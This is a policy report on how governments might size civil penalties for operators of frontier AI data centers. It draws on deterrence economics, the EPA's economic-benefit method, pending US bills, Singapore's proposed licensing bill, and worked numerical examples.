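# How to size civil penalties for operators of frontier AI computing facilities

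## What a civil penalty is and who would pay it

A civil penalty, commonly called a fine, is money that a regulator or court orders a violator to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. Governments use civil penalties to enforce pollution permits, privacy law and safety rules at nuclear plants. A government that licensed the very large data centers where companies train and run advanced AI would probably use them too. Choosing the amount is hard because the companies that own these data centers have revenues in the billions, and a penalty that would close a small factory might be negligible to them.

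US federal rules define "civil penalty" narrowly. Under the Commerce Department's definition, reproduced in Syfert's *15 C.F.R. § 6.1*, federal law must set the amount or a maximum, and an agency must assess or enforce the penalty through an administrative proceeding or a civil action in federal court. FindLaw reproduces nearly the same wording from another federal regulation, alongside a reference to the 2015 statute under which agencies adjust these penalties for inflation. States also have civil penalties under their own laws.

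### How it differs from other payments

Suppose an operator runs gas turbines for six months without an air permit. It gains $5 million by not waiting for the permit, and the exhaust does $2 million of harm to the neighbors. The neighbors could sue for damages, which would compensate them for their $2 million loss. A court might order disgorgement, which would make the operator give up its $5 million profit from the violation. Prosecutors might seek a criminal fine, but they would have to prove the offense beyond reasonable doubt, and usually also that the operator acted knowingly or negligently.

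A civil penalty goes to the state. The regulator has to meet only the civil standard of proof, which is lower than the criminal one, and often does not have to show intent. The penalty need not equal the $2 million or the $5 million, and a legislature can allow more than both, which makes civil penalties useful for deterrence.

The statutory maximum is the most the law allows for one violation, and a regulator can impose far less. According to Broadband Breakfast's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026), state inspectors visited a site in July 2026 and confirmed that MZX Tech LLC, a subsidiary of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had begun building without stormwater permits. Mississippi's environmental agency sent the company two notices of violation, each with a possible penalty of up to $25,000, the maximum, for every day of construction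 without a permit. The company told investors that the total might reach $6.1 million, equal to 244 days at the maximum rate. The agency would not confirm that figure, and the penalty remains undecided while the two sides negotiate a settlement.

### Four kinds of operator

From here on, "frontier compute operator" means a company that runs a data center or cluster large enough to train or serve the most capable AI models. The same penalty would hurt some of these companies much more than others.

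Microsoft is a diversified cloud company that rents out computing power and also sells office software and games. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, puts Microsoft's capital spending for the calendar year at about $170 billion, out of more than $700 billion for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta combined. CoreWeave specializes in renting out AI computing and has borrowed heavily to build it. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*, reports $46.9 billion of debt at the end of September, against expected 2026 revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion.

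SpaceX, SpaceXAI's parent, develops AI and runs its own clusters. It also leases computing capacity to Anthropic and Google (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). Its AI segment's capital spending was $16.4 billion in the third quarter, more than twice the segment's revenue (EconoTimes, *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex*, 2026). MZX Tech, the company in the Mississippi case, is a subsidiary tied to a single location. SpaceX reports revenue by business segment rather than by subsidiary, so the best public measure of MZX Tech's size is the $20 billion data center planned for its site.

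| Operator | Kind | Revenue, July–September 2026 | Profit or loss, same quarter | Capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Diversified cloud company | $92.3 billion | $36.6 billion profit | About $170 billion |
| CoreWeave | Specialist AI cloud | $3.66 billion | $709 million loss | $37–39 billion |
| SpaceX | AI developer with its own clusters | $14.6 billion, of which AI $7.56 billion | $4.4 billion profit | About $70 billion (analysts' figure) |
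| MZX Tech | Single-site subsidiary | Within SpaceX's figures | Within SpaceX's figures | $20 billion planned for one facility |

A $100 million penalty would equal about six hours of Microsoft's profit last quarter, but nearly half of CoreWeave's operating income of $207 million. CoreWeave's interest payments that quarter were $846 million, about four times its operating income. It could still pay the penalty, since it expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. Borrowing would be a worse option. Its finance chief has ruled out new unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and Dina reports that CoreWeave's junk bonds pay about twice the 7% to 7.5% under discussion for its next loan, which would be backed by customer contracts.

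A penalty scaled to revenue might be tiny if the law counted only the revenue of MZX Tech, the subsidiary, because a company that exists to build one site may have little or no income until the site opens. The possible $6.1 million penalty equals about 55 minutes of third-quarter revenue at its parent, SpaceX, and about 0.03% of the cost of the planned data center. EU law addresses this with the concept of an undertaking, meaning the whole economic unit, which often includes a parent and its subsidiaries.

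These categories overlap, which affects who is liable. Anthropic trains and serves its models partly on other companies' machines. Herrera reports that it has committed at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft for computing between November 2026 and May 2033. A facility licence would bind Microsoft as the landlord, while a law about AI models would bind Anthropic as the tenant. If an unreported training run took place in a rented building, the regulator would need to know which company had to report it.

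### What a licence might require

A facility licence would make permission to operate depend on meeting certain duties. Four are plausible, and versions of most of them already appear in other laws and bills.

A licence might require the operator to report large training runs. The frontier AI laws of California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 computational operations to define a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The licence could use the same threshold and require notice before any run expected to cross it. An operator that hosted a run of 2 × 10^26 operations without giving notice would violate this duty.

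An operator might also have to check who its customers are. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required something similar. According to LegiPlex's summary, the bill called for written procedures for any customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, including an assessment of whether the customer intended to train one. A typical violation would be renting tens of thousands of chips to a newly formed shell company without asking who owns it.

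Security duties would require operators to protect the chips and the model weights, which are the files of learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. An operator would breach these duties if, for example, it left a former contractor's administrator account active for months on the machines that store a customer's weights.

Only the last duty, to get permits before building or operating, has led to real cases. Besides the stormwater matter, SpaceXAI faces a lawsuit over the gas turbines that power its data centers near Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, alleges that the company installed and ran dozens of them unlawfully, and Law360's *XAI Fails To Dodge Miss. NAACP Pollution Suit* reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. According to Broadband Breakfast, Mississippi's environmental agency had allowed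 69 temporary turbines to run without a permit, relying on a federal exemption that the judge read as meant for mobile generators. The agency replied that it is not a party to the suit and that the order does not bind it. If an operator broke the law with its regulator's approval, a fair penalty would have to take that approval into account.

### What is in force and what is only proposed

No US law appears to license a computing facility because it can train or serve frontier AI. There is no clear example abroad either, although this is hard to confirm for every country. Operators today do need ordinary water, air and construction permits, and the Mississippi penalties come from those permitting rules.

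The US frontier AI laws apply to developers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in 2026. None of them requires a data center to have a licence to operate. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary testing of new models before release.

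Several bills in Congress do concern facilities. All are only proposals:

- Senator Mark Warner's S.5054 would make data centers with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more disclose their water and electricity use, with daily penalties for failures. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out a hole in the draft: it names no federal agency to assess or collect the penalty where a state chooses not to enforce the rules itself.
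- H.R. 9183 would require yearly environmental reports from AI data centers above 50 megawatts. If a report were six months late, the Environmental Protection Agency could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay, but the bill sets no dollar amount, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes.
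- A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction of AI data centers above 20 megawatts until a federal framework exists. It would also give communities the power to approve or reject projects, according to Oladimeji (2026), in *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders unveil AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.
- The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) would apply the penalties of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the main US consumer protection statute, to violations.

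The moratorium bill is the closest to licensing because it would block new facilities until the government set conditions for them. The other three are mainly about disclosure, and an operator that paid its penalties could keep running its facility.

Other bills would regulate the models. Warner's S.5061 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model at least 21 days before release, but the agency could not stop the release. King & Spalding describe this as a mandatory checkpoint "without a formal licensing regime." The stricter S.2938 would bar anyone from deploying an advanced AI system without taking part in a federal testing program, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. That is close to a licence for the model, though not for the building. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would license the independent auditors who check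 developers' work, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

None of this is likely to become law soon. King & Spalding judged in July that the Warner bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the Congress that takes office in January 2027.

Singapore is closer to having a real facility licence. Its government introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 that would create two licensing regimes, one for the security and resilience of major cloud services and data centers and the other for environmental sustainability (MDDI, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy*, 2026). The act would take effect only on a date that the minister appoints (Parliament of Singapore, *Digital Infrastructure Bill*, 2026).

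The Singapore thresholds are based on power capacity, not AI capability. The resilience licence would apply from 10 megawatts of computing equipment and the sustainability licence from 3 megawatts, according to otp.sg's *Singapore’s Proposed Digital Infrastructure Bill*. A frontier data center would easily exceed both thresholds, but so would many ordinary ones. The 10-megawatt rule covers only data centers that serve other businesses, according to Singapore Law Watch, so an AI developer that built a cluster only for its own use would seem to need only the sustainability licence.

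### The steps in sizing a penalty

With no frontier facility licence to copy, a government has to build its penalties from theory and from the experience of other regulators. The work falls into a rough order:

1. Decide how large a penalty must be to deter. The starting point is the expected penalty, which is the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection, the chance that the regulator finds and penalizes the violation.
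2. Estimate the economic benefit, meaning what the operator gained by violating: the costs it avoided or delayed, and the profit it earned by acting sooner.
3. Estimate the probability of detection, and try to raise it. One divided by that probability is the detection multiplier, the factor that makes up for violations that escape.
4. Choose a ceiling. This may be a fixed sum or a turnover cap, a maximum set as a share of the company's annual revenue, usually worldwide.
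5. Decide how to count violations. A per-day penalty treats each day of a continuing violation as a separate one. The EU also has the periodic penalty payment, a daily charge that runs until the company obeys an order.
6. Grade violations by severity level. Each level has a base penalty, the starting amount, which the regulator then raises or lowers for the facts of the case.
7. Check that the penalty will hold up in court and that the company can pay it. If deterrence requires more than the company has, the regulator is in what economists call a deterrence trap.
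8. Ask whether the operator would still rather pay than comply. If it would, the fine is only a cost of doing business, and the regulator needs another sanction, such as suspending the licence.

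## Working out how large a penalty must be to deter

An operator that cares only about profit will break a licence condition if it stands to gain more than it expects to pay in penalties. The modern theory of law enforcement starts from this comparison. Becker (1974, first published in 1968) assumed in *Crime and Punishment* that people commit an offense when they expect to benefit more from it than from other uses of their time and money. This assumption fits a company weighing the cost of a delay against a possible fine, though it may describe impulsive offenses poorly.

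### The basic condition

Call the operator's gain from a violation G, the penalty F and the probability of detection p. An operator that violates gets G for certain and loses F with probability p, so on average it comes out ahead by G − pF. An operator that complies gets neither. Complying is therefore at least as profitable when pF ≥ G, or equivalently when

F ≥ G/p

If the regulator catches one violation in four, the detection multiplier (1/p) is 4, because each penalty has to cover the gain (G) from the violation the regulator caught and from the three it missed. A penalty of exactly G/p leaves the operator indifferent between complying and violating, so in practice the penalty should be somewhat higher.

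### A worked example

All figures in this example are assumed. A facility has revenue of $12 billion a year and earns $10 million a day in operating profit. Its licence requires it to meet a security condition before it starts up, but the operator starts it up 60 days before meeting that condition. If all the profit from those 60 days counts as gain, G is $600 million.

With a one-in-four chance of detection, the penalty must reach $2.4 billion, or $40 million for each day of violation. The result depends heavily on p:

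| Probability of detection | Multiplier | Penalty needed | Per day of violation | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 1 | $600 million | $10 million | 5% |
| 1/2 | 2 | $1.2 billion | $20 million | 10% |
| 1/4 | 4 | $2.4 billion | $40 million | 20% |
| 1/10 | 10 | $6 billion | $100 million | 50% |

These sums are far larger than ordinary permit penalties. Mississippi can charge $25,000 a day for building without a stormwater permit. At that rate, 60 days would cost $1.5 million, which this facility earns in under four hours, so the operator would start early even if it were certain of getting caught.

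F stands for everything the operator loses when the regulator catches it. If a court also made the operator give up its $600 million profit, the civil penalty would need to be $1.8 billion rather than $2.4 billion.

The condition also shows how often the regulator must catch violations for a given penalty to deter them. If the law capped the penalty for this violation at $1.2 billion, the regulator would have to catch at least half of all such violations.

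The condition does not depend on the size of the company. If Microsoft and a single-site subsidiary each stood to gain $600 million, the same penalty would deter both, provided both could pay it. Large companies tend to need larger penalties because they tend to have more to gain, so revenue is at best a rough proxy for G.

### Gain or harm

G/p is the smallest penalty that stops the violation. Much of the economic literature instead recommends H/p, where H is the harm that the violation causes. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) gives the example of an act that does $1,000 of harm and has a 25% chance of being detected. The fine should be $4,000, so that the expected fine equals the harm.

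A penalty of H/p is meant to deter only acts that do more harm than good. In *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, Polinsky and Shavell (2005) define social welfare as the gains people get from their acts, minus the harm those acts do and the costs of enforcement. They describe a firm that can either discharge a pollutant or pay to haul it to a waste site. If hauling cost $1.5 million and the discharge did $1 million of harm, a firm facing an expected fine of $1 million would discharge the pollutant. By this definition of welfare, that is the right outcome because hauling would cost more than the harm it prevented.

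The same reasoning can justify a licence violation. If 60 days of early operation did $200 million of expected harm, a harm-based penalty at p = 1/4 would be $800 million. The operator would expect to pay $200 million and gain $600 million, so it would start early. A gain-based penalty of $2.4 billion would stop it. If the harm were $2 billion instead, the harm-based penalty would be $8 billion, and either penalty would deter the operator. So if the estimates are accurate, the two penalties lead to different behavior only when the operator gains more than others lose.

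Whether to allow the violation in that case depends on whether the operator's gain should count as a benefit to society. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that it should, and asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on a murderer's or arsonist's gain from the crime. Polinsky and Shavell accept that leaving out such gains would strengthen the case for complete deterrence. Becker reached a similar result while counting them. He concluded that if every offense of some kind causes more harm than gain, and enforcement costs nothing, the best policy is to set penalties high enough to eliminate the offense.

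For the main conditions of a facility licence, G/p seems the better starting point. A legislature that requires an operator to secure its model weights before starting up has presumably decided that no operator should start up without doing so, however profitable it would be. H/p suits minor duties better. If an operator files a water-use report three days late because its staff were dealing with a power failure, the delay does little harm, and making operators spend heavily to avoid ever being late would be wasteful.

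A harm-based penalty should also cover the cost of imposing it. *Enforcement Costs and the Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1990) gives the example of a polluter who does $10,000 of harm and has a 50% chance of being detected, where imposing the fine costs the state $3,000. The right fine is $23,000, which is twice the harm, because the chance of detection is only 50%, plus the $3,000 cost of imposing the fine.

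### The danger of underestimating the gain

A serious weakness of gain-based penalties is that they can fail to deter if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) illustrates this with a person who gains $1,000 from an act, where the court estimates the gain at $950 and sets the penalty at that amount. Even if detection is certain, the person comes out $50 ahead, and will act whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on the harm would still deter, even if the court's estimate of the harm were far off.

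They also calculated how much such errors would reduce social welfare in a hypothetical population of one million people, whose gains and harms each ranged from $1 to $100. When the authorities could misjudge both gain and harm by up to $1, social welfare fell 32% below the ideal under gain-based penalties and less than 1% under harm-based ones. When the possible error in harm rose to $25, the loss was 35% under gain-based penalties and 4% under harm-based ones.

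In the worked example, a regulator that estimated the operator's profit at $9.5 million a day instead of $10 million would set the penalty at $2.28 billion. The operator would expect to pay $570 million for a gain of $600 million, so the penalty would fail to deter it. This matters because the operator knows its own profits much better than the regulator does.

Polinsky and Shavell suggest remedying this, at the end of the same paper, by adding a margin to the estimated gain. A 25% margin would raise the penalty in the example to $3 billion. That would still deter if the regulator had underestimated the gain by a fifth, or if the true chance of detection were one in five instead of one in four, but not if both were true.

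Setting the penalty too high does limited harm, because an operator can avoid it entirely by meeting the condition. Polinsky and Shavell argue in their 1998 survey that when a rule punishes only those who fall below a set standard, a higher fine does not lead anyone to take too much care, as long as the authorities make no mistakes. A sensible rule for serious violations would therefore be to start from G/p plus a margin, and go up to H/p where the harm is known and larger than the gain.

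### Becker's case for high penalties and few inspections

Operators in this model respond only to the product pF, so a regulator can achieve the same deterrence with a small penalty and frequent inspections or with a large penalty and rare ones. Inspections cost money, but collecting a large fine costs little more than collecting a small one, and the fine is only a transfer from the company to the state. Becker concluded that if offenders care only about the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to bring p close to zero and make F very large.

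Polinsky and Shavell (1984) prove in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* that when everyone has the same wealth, the best fine is an offender's whole wealth. If the fine were lower, the state could raise it to that level and lower the probability of detection in proportion. The expected fine would not change, so neither would the number of offenses, but the state would spend less on catching people.

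In the worked example, a $6 billion penalty with a one-in-ten chance of detection deters as much as a $1.2 billion penalty with a one-in-two chance. If the chance of detection were one in a hundred, the penalty would have to be $60 billion, or five years of the facility's revenue.

Becker's argument is a useful criticism of existing penalties, even for those who reject its extreme conclusion. In their 2005 survey, Polinsky and Shavell observe that fines for corporate health and safety violations are often minuscule compared with the company's assets. They cite Cohen's 1989 estimate that monetary sanctions on corporations averaged only 33% of the harm done, although that figure left out restitution, civil penalties and private lawsuits. Where fines are so low, a government could raise them a good deal before the problems below arise.

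### Why the penalty should not be as high as possible

If G/p or H/p exceeds a company's wealth, no fine it can pay will deter it, a problem known as the deterrence trap. The regulator then has to raise p instead. Polinsky and Shavell (1984) compare a richer and a poorer group with the same chance of detection and find that the richer group should face a higher fine. The poorer group's wealth limits its fine to a level that deters too little, but the state can raise the richer group's fine above that level at no extra cost. This is one theoretical reason to let maximum penalties rise with company size.

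Risk aversion also counts against extreme penalties. A risk-averse person would rather pay $600 for certain than face a one-in-ten chance of paying $6,000. A smaller fine is therefore enough to deter such a person, and a very large one burdens those who offend anyway with worry. Kaplow (1989), in *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, showed that this burden can matter even when the act should never happen. In one of his numerical examples, no act does more good than harm, but deterring everyone would be too expensive, and the best fine is about 83% of the most that offenders could pay. When he made detection cheaper, the best policy was to deter everyone with the maximum fine, since nobody would then bear the risk.

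This objection is probably weaker for large companies than for individuals. Shareholders who own many stocks can tolerate a gamble by one company. An operator with heavy debts might fear a single $6 billion penalty much more than ten penalties of $600 million, since the single one could ruin it. But a company already close to insolvency might welcome the gamble, because its creditors would bear any loss beyond what the company is worth. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the chance of conviction deters more than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this is true only of offenders who like risk.

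Raising the penalty can also lower the chance of detection. Becker acknowledged that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe, and Polinsky and Shavell added in a 1990 paper that offenders may try harder to hide. If doubling the penalty in the worked example to $4.8 billion led operators to conceal early starts so well that p fell from 1/4 to 1/10, the expected penalty would drop from $600 million to $480 million, and the larger penalty would deter less.

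#### Mistaken findings

Regulators and courts sometimes clear a violator or punish a company that complied. Both mistakes weaken deterrence. Clearing violators makes violations cheaper. Punishing compliant companies makes compliance less valuable, since the company may have to pay anyway. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey expresses this with two error rates: εA is the chance that the authorities clear a violator they have investigated, and εC is the chance that they punish a compliant company they have investigated. If p is now the chance of an investigation, the condition becomes

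F ≥ G / [p(1 − εA − εC)]

If the chance of wrongly clearing a violator (εA) is 10% and the chance of wrongly penalizing a compliant operator (εC) is 5%, the penalty needed to deter in the worked example rises from $2.4 billion to about $2.8 billion. An operator that obeyed the law would then face an expected penalty of about $35 million.

If the state followed Becker and cut investigations to one in ten, the penalty would have to be about $7.1 billion. The expected cost to a compliant operator would still be $35 million, but it would come as a 1-in-200 chance of losing $7.1 billion. Some operators would spend too much guarding against that risk, for example by keeping a finished data center idle for weeks after it had met every condition. Spending money on accurate findings therefore allows lower penalties and protects operators who comply.

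#### Marginal deterrence

If every violation carries the maximum penalty, an operator that has decided to break the law has no reason to choose a less harmful way of doing it. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 and so may as well take $5,000. The extra deterrence that comes from punishing worse acts more heavily is called marginal deterrence.

An operator rushing to meet a customer's deadline might start up with a security system that works but is not yet certified, or with no security system at all. If both violations carry a $2.4 billion penalty and the same chance of detection, the operator will choose whichever saves more money, which may well be the second. A flat $2.4 billion penalty also gives operators a reason to prolong a violation. If running unlicensed for 120 days is no easier to detect than running for 60, an operator could gain $1.2 billion from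 the longer violation while its expected penalty stayed at $600 million. A charge of $40 million a day would remove that incentive.

Penalties should therefore rise with harm, so most of them must be below the maximum. Polinsky and Shavell show in the 2005 survey that, when the same person can choose between two harmful acts, it is best to set the penalty for the less harmful one below H/p, even though more people will then commit it. In the worked example, if the operator could pay at most $3 billion and early starts required a penalty of $2.4 billion, the penalty for any worse violation could be at most $600 million higher. The regulator could ease this problem by assigning more inspectors to the worst violations, so that those carried a higher chance of detection as well as a higher penalty.

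Another argument against Becker's policy is that one inspection often reveals many kinds of violation. An inspector at a data center might find an unpermitted turbine, an unlocked server room and a missing customer record on the same visit. Making fewer visits to save money on minor violations would also reduce the chance of finding serious ones, for which the penalty may already be at its limit. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that in such cases the state should inspect often enough to deter the most harmful acts and use moderate fines for the rest.

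### When the harm could be catastrophic

The model works least well for violations that could contribute to a disaster. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why liability after the event deters poorly in such cases. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all anyone can take. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

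Suppose a security flaw at a frontier AI data center has a 1-in-1,000 chance of letting someone steal a model and do $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, and fixing the flaw would cost $100 million, so the operator should fix it. But if the company is worth $50 billion and pays only after a disaster, its expected loss is at most $50 million. That is less than the cost of the fix, so the company will leave the flaw in place.

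The state can do better by penalizing the flaw itself. Polinsky and Shavell's 2005 survey gives the example of a substandard chemical tank with a 10% chance of a spill that would do $10 million of harm. A $1 million fine for using the tank would deter as well as a $10 million fine after a spill, and the owner is more likely to be able to pay it. For the security flaw, H/p with a one-in-four chance of detection is $4 billion, which a $50 billion company could probably pay, whereas no company could pay $1 trillion.

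Shavell's 1986 paper gives a further reason to penalize failures to meet a standard. He compared a rule that makes companies pay for any harm they cause with one that makes them pay only if they were careless. The second rule led companies to take proper care at lower levels of wealth, because a careful company owes nothing. A licence with clear conditions likewise lets operators avoid penalties by complying.

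H is still hard to estimate because there is no record of past disasters from which to work out the chance that a stolen model leads to $1 trillion of damage. If that chance were 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, H would be $10 million instead of $1 billion, and H/p would be $40 million instead of $4 billion. The formula is not much use for setting a penalty when its answer can vary this much.

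The gain-based formula avoids the problem because it does not include H. An operator that leaves the flaw unfixed saves $100 million, so at p = 1/4 a penalty above $400 million would deter it, whatever the true risk of disaster. The legislature still has to decide that operators must fix such flaws when it writes the licence condition, but for that it needs to believe only that the expected harm exceeds the cost of the fix. Beyond that, marginal deterrence requires only a ranking of violations by how dangerous they are. Experts could probably agree on much of that ranking even if they disagreed widely about the dollar amounts.

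Catastrophic harm also changes how much the state should spend on detection. Economists usually recommend tolerating some violations to save on enforcement, because people who are barely willing to offend gain nearly as much as the harm they cause, so society loses little when they do. That reasoning fails when the harm far exceeds anything an operator could gain. In a footnote to their 1984 paper, Polinsky and Shavell note that if no offender's gain can exceed the harm, it may be best to set the probability of detection high enough to deter everyone.

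A government could also control who enters the business. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, examined rules that require companies to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance before they start a risky activity. These rules can make companies more careful, but may also shut out smaller firms that ought to be allowed in. Compulsory insurance reduces risk only if the insurer can see how careful the company is. An insurer that couldn't check a data center's security would charge careful and careless operators the same premium, and the careless ones would have less reason to improve than if they had no insurance.

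## Estimating what the operator gains by violating

A regulator needs an estimate of G, the operator's gain, to use the condition F ≥ G/p. Since 1978, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has based civil penalties under the main air and water pollution laws on the violator's gain, according to the EPA Science Advisory Board's *An Advisory of the Illegal Competitive Advantage (ICA) Economic Benefit (EB) Advisory* (2005), a review by a panel of mostly academic economists.

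### The EPA's method

The EPA builds a penalty from an economic benefit component, which recovers what the violator gained, and a gravity component, which reflects how serious the violation was. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2005) that it adds the gravity component so that violators end up worse off than companies that complied.

Officials usually calculate the economic benefit with a computer model called BEN, which the EPA introduced in 1984 for settlement talks. At trial, the agency relies on an expert witness instead. BEN covers delayed costs, such as equipment the violator bought late, and avoided costs, such as wages and electricity it never paid for.

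Suppose a security system costs $100 million to install and $20 million a year to run, and a data center operator installs it 60 days late. Leaving out tax and inflation, which BEN includes, the calculation would go like this:

1. **Delayed cost.** The operator could invest the $100 million elsewhere for 60 days. At a return of 10% a year, that is worth about $1.6 million.
2. **Avoided cost.** The operator saves 60 days of running costs, or about $3.3 million.
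3. **Discounting and compounding.** BEN converts all the costs of complying on time and of complying late to their value on the day the violation began, and takes the difference. Here it is about $4.8 million. BEN then adds a return up to the day the violator pays. If that were two years later, the economic benefit would be about $5.8 million.
4. **Gravity.** Officials rank the violation by its actual or possible harm and its importance to the regulatory scheme, and add a dollar amount for that rank.
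5. **Adjustment.** They raise or lower the total for willfulness, cooperation, past violations and ability to pay.

None of these steps accounts for the probability of detection, an omission the EPA Science Advisory Board panel criticized. If the EPA caught one violation in four, the gravity component would have to be at least three times the economic benefit for the penalty to deter violations.

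### Profit from opening early

BEN compares only costs and leaves out revenue, on the assumption that the violator would have sold just as much if it had complied. That assumption is reasonable for a factory that could have fitted a filter and kept running, but not for a data center that had no right to open yet. In the worked example from the previous section, the operator earned $600 million by starting up 60 days early. The $4.8 million it saved on the security system is less than 1% of that.

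The EPA calls gains of this kind "illegal competitive advantage" and counts starting operation before approval as one example. It has no formula for them. In its 2005 notice, the agency said it would examine them case by case because no single model could handle the range of situations. NEWMOA's *EcBen and BEN Model 2021* (2022), a set of training slides for state officials, still lists "wrongful profits" as something BEN does not calculate.

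The advisory panel thought the EPA's categories were unhelpful and proposed asking how much the company's profits rose because of the violation. The panel reasoned that when a company starts operating before it has approval, its sales are illegal until the approval arrives, so the profit on them is part of the gain.

An operator would probably reply that it could have ordered the security system two months sooner and opened lawfully on the same day, so it gained only the $4.8 million. The panel's advice partly supports this argument. The panel told the EPA to use delayed and avoided costs wherever possible, and to estimate profits only when the cost figure would be clearly and substantially wrong. For a company that breaks the rules to fill an unexpected order, the panel even suggested using what compliance would have cost with enough notice.

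That approach would deter poorly here. An operator planning a year ahead saves only $4.8 million by neglecting security. But once the system is running late, the operator must either open illegally or wait, and waiting costs it $600 million. A penalty based on $4.8 million would not affect that choice. A licensing law should therefore define the gain from an early start as the profit earned before the operator met the conditions.

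The regulator should not add the avoided running costs to the profit. If the operator had waited, it would have had no data center running and no security staff to pay, so the $600 million is already its entire gain from violating.

### Where the $600 million comes from

The example assumes revenue of $12 billion a year, which is $32.9 million a day. An operating margin of about 30% leaves $10 million a day in profit, or $600 million over 60 days.

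This is profit before tax. BEN uses after-tax figures, because companies pay tax on their profits but usually cannot deduct civil penalties. At an assumed 25% tax rate, the operator would keep $450 million, so a penalty of that size would cancel the gain if detection were certain. Using the pre-tax figure adds a safety margin of a third.

If the facility in the example has a capacity of one gigawatt, it earns $12 million a year per megawatt. There is little 2026 evidence to check this figure against. Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out AI computing, signed four contracts in the second quarter worth an average of more than $1 billion each. *Nebius(NBIS.US)Q2电话会* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界, reports that they bring in $20 million to $25 million per megawatt but does not state the period. If that is annual revenue, the example's figure is about half the current market rate.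 If it is the total for a two-year contract, the example is about right, and for a longer contract it is too high.

Another Nebius deal allows a rough check. Nebius is to supply Microsoft with computing from a 300-megawatt data center in Vineland, New Jersey, as part of a $17 billion deal (WHYY's *Vineland data center fined $1M for operating natural gas generators without permit* (2026)). Assuming the deal runs for five years and uses only this site, it would bring in about $11 million a year per megawatt.

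The margin is also uncertain. Nebius expects a margin of about 40% for 2026, before subtracting interest, tax and depreciation (the fall in the value of its equipment). CoreWeave's operating margin, which is after depreciation, was under 6% from July to September 2026, with income of $207 million on revenue of $3.66 billion. The better measure subtracts only the costs the operator would have saved by waiting. Chips go out of date whether or not anyone is using them, so waiting would have saved little depreciation, and a figure closer to Nebius's seems right. The gain in the example would be about $790 million with a 40% margin and about $110 million with CoreWeave's.

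### Income that is postponed, lost or multiplied

The $600 million estimate is also too high if waiting would have delayed those 60 days of income rather than eliminated them. Suppose a customer has signed up for five years of service, starting whenever the facility opens. If the operator waited, the contract would start and end 60 days later. The operator would give up $600 million now and receive $600 million at the end of the contract. At a discount rate of 10%, the later payment is worth $373 million today, so the gain from opening early is $227 million.

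The estimated gain rises again if the chips lose value while idle. If newer chips had driven down rental prices so that the same chips could earn only $4 million a day by the end of the five years, the 60 postponed days would bring in $240 million. That is worth $149 million today, so the gain would be $451 million. If the chips were worthless by then, the gain would be the full $600 million. A regulator should not add the chips' lost value to the gain, because a chip's value comes from the income it can still earn, which this calculation already includes.

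The gain could also exceed $600 million if opening early gave the operator a lead over its rivals. For example, it might win a customer that would otherwise have gone elsewhere, and earn $200 million of profit a year from that customer for three years. That profit would be worth about $500 million today, raising the total gain to $1.1 billion.

The advisory panel accepted that such later profits belong in the calculation, but wanted to limit how far ahead the EPA looked. Its example was a company that opens six months early in a market where sales take a year to reach their full level. If the company had opened lawfully, it would have reached full sales 18 months after the date of the illegal opening, so the head start can affect sales until then. The panel thought claims of a permanent gain in market share would probably be too speculative to withstand scrutiny. For AI developers, such a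 limit could leave out a large part of the gain, since a developer might open a cluster early mainly to release a model before its competitors.

| Assumption | Gain from 60 days | Penalty needed if p = 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Worked example | $600 million | $2.4 billion |
| Income only postponed by 60 days | $227 million | $0.9 billion |
| Postponed, and chips earn less later | $451 million | $1.8 billion |
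| Early start also wins a customer | $1.1 billion | $4.4 billion |
| Revenue of $20–25 billion a year, 40% margin | $1.3–1.6 billion | $5.3–6.6 billion |

These estimates differ by a factor of about seven, although all of them cover 60 days at the same one-gigawatt facility. The operator's gain depends as much on the terms of the customer's contract as on the size of the data center.

### The Vineland penalty

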